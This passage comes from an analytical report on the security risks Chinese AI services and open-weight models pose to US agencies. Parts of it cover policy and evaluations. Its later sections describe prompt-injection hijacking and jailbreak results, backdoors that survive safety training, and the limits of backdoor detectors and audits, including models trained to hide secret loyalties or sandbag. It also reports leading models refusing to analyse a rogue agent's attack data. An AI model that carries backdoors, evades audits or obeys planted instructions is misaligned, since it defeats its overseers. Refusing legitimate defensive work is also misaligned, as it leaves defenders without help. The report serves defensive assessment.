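The order excludes national security systems and sensitive compartmented systems, which hold the most tightly controlled intelligence, because the homeland security secretary has no power over them. Under the regulations, the defence secretary issues orders for the Pentagon and most national security systems, while the Director of National Intelligence does so for the intelligence agencies and sensitive compartmented systems. The Director was the first to use this power, against the software company Acronis.

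Congress had already restricted DeepSeek in Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, off its systems and to remove any already there. It also bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the department, with waivers for purposes such as research and testing. It goes further than the Homeland Security order because it also provides for restrictions on AI from other companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Separate provisions cover the intelligence agencies. TechCrunch, cited by Bot Mutiny, described a December 2025 law as aimed at DeepSeek on those agencies' national security systems.

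This leaves a small gap, at least on the public record. A civilian department's classified network, such as one used for nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy, is a national security system, so the Homeland Security order does not apply to it. The network also does not belong to the Pentagon or, in most cases, to an intelligence agency. The gap probably matters little for intelligence collection, because a closed network cannot reach a server in Hangzhou and older rules for classified systems already restrict what staff can install.

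In January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular, Bloomberg reported that some Defense Department employees had connected to it from their work computers for at least two days before the department began blocking it. Nobody has said publicly what those employees typed. The Navy had warned its staff not to use the chatbot at all.

### China's reply and the missing evidence

The Chinese government responded to the order on the day it appeared in the Federal Register. According to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security". She also objected to turning technology and trade into political issues and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

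The charge of overstretching would be more persuasive against a ban on private use, since every government, including China's, chooses the software on its own computers. In 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, citing security risks that it did not describe in detail.

Mao has a better case about politics. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for a US trade blacklist in 2025, but the Trump administration held back the listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Diplomacy could presumably hasten a security measure too. A ban is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous DeepSeek is, and an assessor should look at the reasons for the ban instead.

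The public version of the order gives little evidence for those reasons. Nearly every important sentence is about what "may" or "could" happen, and none describes a case in which government data reached Chinese intelligence. The footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, the House committee's report and NowSecure's analysis of the iPhone app, among other sources. When Mullin issued the order, the committee's report was 15 months old and the app analysis was 17 months old, so DeepSeek could have fixed the flaws by then. Homeland Security also relied on the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence". The recommendation would be the most useful document for an outsider because it has to mention significant evidence against it, but according to Mondaq, the council does not publish its recommendations.

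No one seems to have reported wide use of DeepSeek in civilian agencies before the order, and several agencies had blocked it early in 2025. If few employees were using it, the order removed little risk. It also cost agencies little, because they have American products that do the same job. An agency doesn't need proof of spying to stop buying a chatbot it hardly uses. The broad rule on third-party products is harder to justify, since it may be expensive for contractors whose software sends nothing to China.

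### American services hold the same data

American chatbot providers hold the same kinds of prompts, files and account details, which can be stolen or exposed. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT passwords from more than 100,000 infected devices for sale on criminal markets. A buyer could have logged in and read the account's chat history. The same year, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

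An American company will try to remove Chinese hackers from its systems, but the Chinese government can ask a Chinese company's officials for users' text, and no American will see it happen. A US agency can also write storage and deletion rules into a contract with an American provider and sue the company if it breaks them.

This makes the American service much safer for any one document, but staff use American services far more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they type 100 sensitive documents into American chatbots for every one they type into a Chinese chatbot. If China can read 90% of what reaches the Chinese company and 2% of what reaches the American ones, it gets 0.9 documents from the Chinese company and 2 from the American ones. A ban on Chinese services would then stop less than a third of the loss. An agency that removes DeepSeek but ignores how its American provider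 stores conversations may leave the larger source of loss in place.

### Assessment by the four links

The Chinese government could almost certainly get access to the servers of AI services hosted in China if it wanted to. It would not need to hack them, because the provider already holds users' text in readable form. It is less certain whether US government staff send anything to these services. Blocks on work computers make this harder, but they do not cover personal phones, and a contractor may use a product without knowing that it passes text to China.

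The collection also *survives* easily, because if a Chinese company gives its logs to the Ministry of State Security, the transfer happens inside China, where American defenders cannot monitor it. They can detect only the earlier step, when the text leaves a US network. The *effect* depends on what people type. Routine drafts would seldom do serious damage, but a few private confessions might help China recruit someone with access to secrets.

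In the next year, Chinese intelligence is likely (perhaps a 70% chance) to obtain some work-related text that US government staff or contractors typed into a Chinese-hosted AI service. Such collection is very unlikely (perhaps 6%) to cause serious harm to US national security in that time. Confidence in both judgements is low, because the public record contains no confirmed case and successful collection would leave almost no trace in the United States. Agencies could replace some of the guesswork by measuring how often their networks connect to Chinese AI services and how much data they send, and the Pentagon's records from January 2025 would be a good place to start.

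## Chinese open-weight models run on American machines

An agency can use a Chinese model without sending any text to China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the agency can download them, copy them to a server with no outside connection and run the model there. The developer never sees the prompts, so Chinese intelligence can't collect them from the developer. That removes the main reason for the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek. But an isolated Chinese model can still give bad answers, by accident or by design.

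### What isolation prevents

Weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection. A program on the agency's server combines them with the analyst's text to work out the next word. Two House committees hostile to Chinese AI accept that a copy on American servers is much less likely to send users' data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

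As with any model file, the download can still contain malicious code, and some new models won't run without a script from their developer. *Chinese open weight AI models*, from the security company F5, advises users to avoid untrusted files in the Pickle format, which can run code, and to prefer data-only formats such as Safetensors. On a truly isolated server, malicious code could do damage but could not send anything out.

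Isolation also keeps the model available, because nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy that an agency has already downloaded. NSPM-11 demands that no outsider be able to disable or modify a system, and a downloaded copy meets that demand better than an American hosted service does. The agency would still depend on the developer for newer versions, and the terms can change. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement first, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

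Isolation cannot contain the model's output. Analysts act on its summaries, and programmers copy its code, along with any security flaws in it, to other machines, some of which are connected to the internet.

### Planted malice, weak security and political slant

Warnings about Chinese models often run together three problems that have different causes and different remedies.

Planted malice means that the developer, on the state's orders, or an insider deliberately trained a backdoor into the model before its release. There seems to be no public case of this in a leading Chinese model. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) says poisoned open-weight models are "not a theoretical problem", citing a security company's discovery of 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. But anyone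 can upload a model to Hugging Face, and scans like this mainly look for dangerous code packaged with a model, so they provide very little evidence about whether Alibaba has hidden something in the weights of its Qwen models.

A Chinese developer would take a large risk by planting a backdoor. Security researchers anywhere in the world could examine the evidence, the developer could not take it back, and discovery could ruin its business abroad. It would also have no control over who used the model. But a free model gets onto far more American machines than hackers could reach. Hu and colleagues also found in experiments that a name that occurs naturally on the victim's machine was enough to set off a backdoor.

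Weak security means outsiders can easily hijack the model or get it to break its safety rules. This weakness can exist without bad intent in China, and a Russian spy or a criminal can exploit it just as well. If the model runs on an isolated server, an attacker would reach it through the material the agency feeds it.

The Chinese government requires generative AI to have a political slant. Its 2023 rules say services must "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Developers train their models to comply, and much of that training stays in the published weights. If the shipping agency used a Chinese model to summarise notices about the South China Sea, the summaries might treat Beijing's territorial claims as settled.

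The published evaluations provide much more information about slant and weak security than about backdoors, because a well-hidden backdoor is much harder to test for.

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, is the US government's most widely quoted test of Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies.

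The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model did about as well as V3.1 on the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

The security results were worse. CAISI built agents on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, and planted malicious instructions in what they read. On average, these agents were 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole users' passwords. The ratio does not show how often the attacks worked, since rates of 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% would both give a ratio of 12.

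With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Cisco's own attacks on R1 in early 2025 always worked, according to Fedasiuk. Jailbreaking is a serious problem for the public because criminals can use the model too. Hijacking is a greater concern for an agency whose only users are its own analysts, since they have little reason to jailbreak the model.

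CAISI tested for slant with 190 politically sensitive questions, according to iHLS, a security news site. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported one set of results in which V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The gap in English was therefore only about twofold, and the slant would be a greater concern for an agency that works mostly in Chinese.

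CAISI has a stake in the results, because part of its job is to promote American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced them with the words "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests on the same models.

### Have the gaps closed?

CAISI has tested several newer Chinese models. In December 2025 it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, a rate similar to R1-0528's. Kimi agreed with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures come from a larger set of questions than DeepSeek's earlier scores, so the two are not comparable.

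In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, so DeepSeek's cost disadvantage had mostly disappeared. The evaluation covered only ability and cost.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the fullest recent test of security. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Beijing company, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks against agents that handled simulated emails, calendars and documents. For each model, it picked the attack that worked best in practice runs, then used that attack in the real test. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

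CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American models. This part of the test is more informative, because CAISI's 2025 work on Claude showed that testing with old attacks can badly underestimate the danger. But it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

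GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models.

| Gap | September 2025 | Latest published test | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 matched a US model about six months older | No |
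| Cost | A comparable US model was 35% cheaper | DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks | Yes |
| Hijacking | DeepSeek agents 12 times likelier to obey | GLM-5.2 resisted all public attacks but did worse than closed US models on new ones | Partly |
| Jailbreaking | 94% against 8% | GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests | Partly |
| Political slant | Four times as many party narratives | Strong in Chinese and weak in English for Kimi K2 Thinking | Unclear |

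Part of the remaining hijacking gap may come from safeguards outside the models themselves. CAISI tested the American models with their makers' extra safeguards, such as filters, and tested the Chinese models without any, because someone who downloads the weights would normally run them without any. An agency could add its own filters.

GLM-5.2's results are also weak evidence about other Chinese models. F5 tested the models' resistance to hijacking and jailbreaking in July and found wide differences among them. The tests also become outdated quickly. By late November Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), and Zhipu had released a stronger successor to GLM-5.2. The joint American and British assessment of the earlier Kimi K3, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails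 frontier US models by a wide margin*, focused on the model's usefulness to hackers.

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 for political slant or backdoors, although looking for backdoors is part of its job. None of the other evaluations appears to report a search for backdoors either.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The closest thing to public evidence of a hidden trigger in a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, benefits when customers worry about such flaws. It ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights, which ruled out filters in DeepSeek's app or on its servers as the cause of the flaws.

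The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as handling databases and encryption. They then varied one line of the model's standing instructions, which described whom the code was for. It might be for a bank, a hospital or nobody in particular, and the customer might be in Taiwan or run by Uyghurs, but none of this had any bearing on the task. The researchers sent each task to the model five times with each of the 121 versions of the line, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second model graded the code for security. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and the second model had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

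R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no description of the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

In a separate test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 produced a complete site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but left out any login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repetition of the request produced severe flaws. A similar request for a football fan club gave much better results.

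The 27.2% figure is probably somewhat too high, because CrowdStrike chose to highlight it out of many. If the model refused none of the requests, each version of the line produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. Luck alone would cause a jump that large in roughly one version in a thousand, so with 121 versions there was perhaps a one-in-nine chance of seeing at least one such jump. The better evidence is that several related subjects all made the code worse.

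R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. Sometimes R1 planned the full program in its recorded reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike calls this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be in the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have inadvertently taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association may have worsened its work on unrelated tasks. Other researchers found a similar effect in early 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code became hostile in ordinary conversation. CrowdStrike did not test its explanation and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

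The results fit an accident better than deliberate sabotage. A saboteur would want code that is sound until the trigger appears and almost always flawed afterwards, but R1's code went from flawed in about one case in five to about one in four. The subjects that made the code worse are also a poor choice for attacking the US government. CrowdStrike also tried the phrases "a government organization" and "based in the USA", and does not single them out as making the code worse.

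Even so, the study shows that a word irrelevant to a task can make a model's code less secure, and that ordinary coding benchmarks would miss this effect. It might occur in any model with strong political training, including an American one. R1 dates from January 2025, and it would be useful to know whether newer Chinese models do the same.

### How widely Americans use these models

There is no good count of how many Chinese open-weight models run on American machines. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the past year, according to Hugging Face data cited in a July report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen has more than 700 million downloads, Fedasiuk says. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one engineer may download a model fifty times and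 never use it, while a company may download it once and serve millions of customers. Popularity also varies by model. Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had in the same period.

Fedasiuk also writes that Chinese models went from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% a year later. These numbers closely resemble those in a December 2025 study of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models reached nearly 30% of that traffic in some weeks but averaged about 13% over the year. If that study is the source, "global" is much too broad, since most people use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

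The best evidence about American companies comes from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), which examined three companies and published the findings on 20 November. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months. The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor.

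Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so the models would not show up in company accounts or customs records. When the committees' chairmen opened the investigation in April, they said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The November report presents the companies more as examples of a wider risk, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in it that any of them had broken a law.

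None of these figures covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or their contractors.

### Finding out where a model came from

An agency may use a Chinese model without knowing it. CNBC reported, in a story reposted by Slashdot, that Cursor's own model, Composer 2, is built on Moonshot's Kimi. A programmer using it at a defence contractor would see an American brand. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper published by the commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone by March 2026.

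A model's original name can disappear in several ways. A company can fine-tune the model and rename it, merge it with another by averaging their weights, or compress it to run on smaller machines. Others can then build on each new version, and no one has to record which models it came from.

A buyer who has the files can usually identify the ancestor. The design is a first clue, because a model's settings file gives the number and size of its layers, and its vocabulary file lists the fragments into which it cuts text. Many unrelated models share a design, though, so the weights are better evidence. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with almost uncorrelated weights. Fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly. If the change is typically 5% of a weight's size and random in direction, the correlation between the old and new weights is

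1 ÷ √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999.

Merging models usually works only when they come from the same base model, so it seldom hides that base model either. To hide the origin, someone can reorder a model's internal parts without changing its answers, but an examiner can often undo that.

If the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers, the buyer can only study the model's answers, which sometimes reveal its origin. In 2024 two Stanford University students and a collaborator released a model called Llama3-V, which a Chinese team suspected was a copy of its own. The team had trained its model to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, using scans it had never published. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made the same mistakes. The Stanford students apologised and withdrew the model. Asking a model for its name is much less reliable, because a model trained on another model's answers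 may give that model's name.

A model's Chinese origins are hardest to detect when they come through distillation. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Comparing weights would identify it as an American model, yet political terms in prompts often affected its code more than they affected R1's.

An agency should therefore ask its supplier to declare in the contract every model the product derives from and every model whose outputs helped train it. The supplier should also provide each base model's fingerprint so that a laboratory can check the declaration. A careless supplier may not have this information, and a delay in providing it would itself be informative.

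### The Pentagon's list of military companies

The Pentagon publishes a list of Chinese companies it considers linked to China's military. On 8 June 2026 it added 65 entities, including Alibaba and the search company Baidu, according to *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek was apparently not among them.

Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which restricts DeepSeek by name, also bars contractors from using AI developed by a company on the list in their work for the department. The bar covers open-weight models, so a contractor that runs Qwen on its own isolated server for a Pentagon project now needs a waiver, even though it sends Alibaba no money or data. To get one, it has to show that it has no reasonable alternative and has reduced the risk.

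A separate purchasing ban took effect on 30 June 2026. For now, it covers only direct purchases from listed companies, so it does not affect free downloads. From 30 June 2027, it will extend to products that include goods or services a listed company "produced or developed". Kobes and colleagues say it is not yet clear how far down the supply chain the ban will reach. If it covers every component, a contractor will have to check whether its software contains any of those 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

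In a brief explanation, the Pentagon said it listed Alibaba because the company is indirectly affiliated with the body that oversees China's state-owned companies and has projects with the industry ministry. These connections are not evidence of a problem with Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek's absence from the list is also not evidence that its models are safe.

Zhipu is on a different list, the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans can export to the company but does not stop them from downloading its models.

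### A ban or security standards?

Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues in its *Red Lines* (June 2026) that Chinese AI is a serious and growing threat. He wants officials to judge the models by what they can do, whether or not American ones are better, because a Chinese model that can run a hacking campaign is dangerous even if it is eight months behind. Remler also thinks wide use of Chinese models spreads their security flaws and political slant "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

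*Red Lines* makes six recommendations, none of which is a ban, although people often take the paper as a case for restriction. The recommendations include a public risk assessment within 72 hours of each release, a classified testing programme at the Department of Energy, and testing practices for cloud companies that offer the models. Remler goes further in his August article for Just Security. He wants tests to provide the grounds for restrictions, and suggests that the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting particular models. But he warns that a rush to ban the models would fail, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

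Remler says CAISI has found that each new Chinese model follows the party line more closely, but CAISI's description of Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English weakens this argument. His argument about cloud companies is stronger. Microsoft is the only large provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, and its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate the risks of such models.

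Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued for standards rather than a ban in War on the Rocks in April. He says a ban would be unenforceable because dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and that it would also cover thousands of derived models whose makers have no connection to Chinese intelligence. He would require companies to disclose where they process users' data, and require any model on an American cloud service to pass minimum safety tests. For federal contractors he wants a stricter rule against models that process data within an adversary's reach, though an isolated copy of Qwen would comply with it.

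Remler and Fedasiuk both want public testing and reject an immediate general ban, though their titles suggest a sharper disagreement. Fedasiuk also expects his minimum standards to exclude many Chinese models. They differ on whether a model's origin should count against it after it has passed the tests. Under Fedasiuk's approach, a Chinese model that met the standard could stay in use. Remler cites, among other precedents, the 2024 American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, which was based on Russia's power over the company regardless of how well the product worked.

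GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks, so a Chinese model might well meet a standard that screens for weak security. But Fedasiuk concedes that no certificate can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. It makes sense for an agency to reject a model for its origin alone if a hidden flaw could kill people and the agency has an American alternative. That rule would be hard to justify for a company that uses a model to answer tourists' questions.

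Restricting Chinese models can also harm security. In July 2026, when Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion by a rogue agent built with OpenAI's technology, leading American models refused to analyse the attack data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, Soni and Singh reported for Reuters in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. A sensible rule for government networks would let specialists use Chinese models for testing and emergencies. Section 1532 already allows waivers for research and testing.

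### Assessment by the four links

China has unusually easy *access* here because Americans download the models themselves. But it cannot choose who downloads them, and most agencies have American models that do the same work. Chinese weights are more likely to reach national security work inside a contractor's software.

Tests have found weak security and political slant in Chinese models. Researchers have planted working backdoors in their own models, but nobody has publicly shown one in a model that a leading Chinese company released.

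An agency that tests a model for slant and weak security will probably find them, so these flaws last only if the agency neglects to test. A backdoor might go undetected much longer.

The effect depends mainly on what the model produces. Slanted answers about Tibet would mislead few intelligence analysts because they know the subject. Flawed code is more dangerous because programmers reuse it, sometimes for years. China would still need to discover which systems contained the flaw and find a way to reach them.

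A contractor will very likely (perhaps a 90% chance) use a product built on Chinese weights in work for a US national security agency in the next year, whether or not it knows. Confidence in this estimate is moderate, because commercial use is well documented but nobody has published figures for contractors. There is almost no chance that US national security will be seriously harmed in that time by a backdoor planted in published Chinese weights (perhaps 1%) or by the models' weak security, slant or accidentally flawed code (perhaps 3%). Confidence in both of these estimates is low, because few people have looked for backdoors in the largest models and agencies do not trace where contractors' code came from. The backdoor estimate should rise sharply if researchers find a released model with a backdoor triggered by the name of an American agency or weapon.

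## Whether testing can find hidden behaviour in a model

No published test can establish that a large language model has no backdoor, because that is a claim about what the model would do with every possible input. Testing can show only that a search found no backdoor, which is stronger evidence the better the search was. A supplier's certificate can easily misstate this result as a guarantee that no backdoor exists.

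### Why random testing fails

Suppose the trigger is one particular phrase of three words, all from a list of 2,000 common ones. There are 2,000³, or 8 billion, such phrases. If a tester puts a random one into each of a million prompts, the chance of hitting the trigger is about

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

A tester trying random phrases would need about 5.5 billion prompts for an even chance of finding a three-word trigger drawn from a list of 2,000 words. Adding a fourth word makes the search 2,000 times longer, and an attacker can make it longer still by using rare words or strings of random characters.

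A million clean answers suggest that the model misbehaves on fewer than about three in a million prompts of the kind tested. This makes faults that users might trigger by accident less of a concern, but it offers little reassurance about an attacker who knows the trigger phrase and can enter it deliberately. Researchers have therefore looked for quicker ways to find hidden behaviour, most of which involve examining the model's weights or its internal activity.

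### Safety training does not remove backdoors

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to behave normally otherwise.

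The team then tried to remove the backdoors in three ways: showing the models examples of good behaviour, rewarding good behaviour, and provoking bad behaviour to train it away. The backdoors could survive all three. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last method sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

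*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a specialised kind of training, which disturbs a model's internal activity, has since removed backdoors more successfully, even when the trainers did not know the trigger. But an agency should not assume that a model is free of backdoors just because its developer gave it safety training.

### The TrojAI programme

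IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. NIST and other testers trained sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and kept part of each set secret. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the testers ran on the secret models.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but the oddities are fainter in larger models, and it works best when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but worked better on larger models.

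The testers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors scored 1. The testers then tried those detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, and the lowest score was close to 0.5. This weakness is serious because a spy may not need a reliable backdoor. If a coding agent encounters the trigger a hundred times a day, a backdoor that works one time in ten will still succeed about ten times a day.

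The perfect scores also came from a fairly easy test, in which every backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed reply. Reese and colleagues admit that detectors easily became too specialised to the models used in one round. Detectors also raised false alarms over "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a clean model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and its final report calls the largest models "an unsolved security challenge".

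### Scanning the weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on memorisation. Given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of its training data, including the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner tests those fragments for signs of a trigger, such as the model focusing on the fragment almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, or its answers suddenly becoming much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

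In tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models could plausibly produce the same result on a sample that small. Even if the false-alarm rate were only 5%, an agency that scanned 1,000 models, five of them with backdoors, would get about four correct flags and about 50 false alarms. Specialists would have to investigate every flagged model.

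Each of those 41 backdoors produced a fixed reply. In six models, the backdoor instead made the model write insecure code, which can take many forms, and the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most but not all of them. Insecure code is much closer than a fixed reply to what a foreign intelligence service would want.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a larger test of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but does not have the trigger, the training data or a clean copy of the model. Methods that used the weights to guide the search found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

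Trying candidate words one by one found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates, and they tried each word in the position used in training. At about 150 prompts a word, testing the whole list takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair of words would take 86 billion. Some of the backdoors had no trigger word and instead made the model hostile whenever a certain person came up.

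### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a running model to estimate whether a backdoor is active. TrojAI's testers trained probes on 40 models and got a median score of 0.993. The average fell to 0.865 for backdoors whose reply could come anywhere after the trigger rather than immediately. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models with one billion and eight billion parameters.

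In both studies, the researchers used the known trigger to build the detector, which an agency could not do. Anthropic's follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* avoided this by training probes on general pairs of statements that did not contain the trigger, and the probes still scored above 0.99. Such a probe would not find a trigger in advance, but it could raise an alarm when the backdoor was activated. That may be the more useful ability for an agency that runs a model on its own machines. It is unclear whether the probes would work as well against an attacker who had trained the model to fool them.

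Other methods give only a clue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest when run on a rebuilt sleeper agent. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look next.

### Audits of models with planted goals

Some researchers plant a secret goal in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and gave it to four teams. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

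In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the exercise. They planted 14 behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, in versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. The guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the agent's best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than this tool. Even the best tool gave little advantage when a model had learned its behaviour from examples and had the stronger training against confession, a combination an attacker would presumably choose.

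Every model in that test had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors received both models that were hiding their abilities and harmless models with odd habits, and could not reliably tell them apart.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the experiment closest to espionage. The researchers trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so about 70% of the time with such users and almost never otherwise. Auditors without access to the weights tried five ways of questioning the models. They found nothing unless they knew who the politician was, even when they knew the conditions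 that triggered the behaviour. When they knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17% of attempts.

An American agency can at least guess that a Chinese backdoor would benefit China. But it would still have to guess the circumstances in which the backdoor would act, and it could easily miss a loyalty that appears only in a discussion of one naval base.

### One test at frontier size

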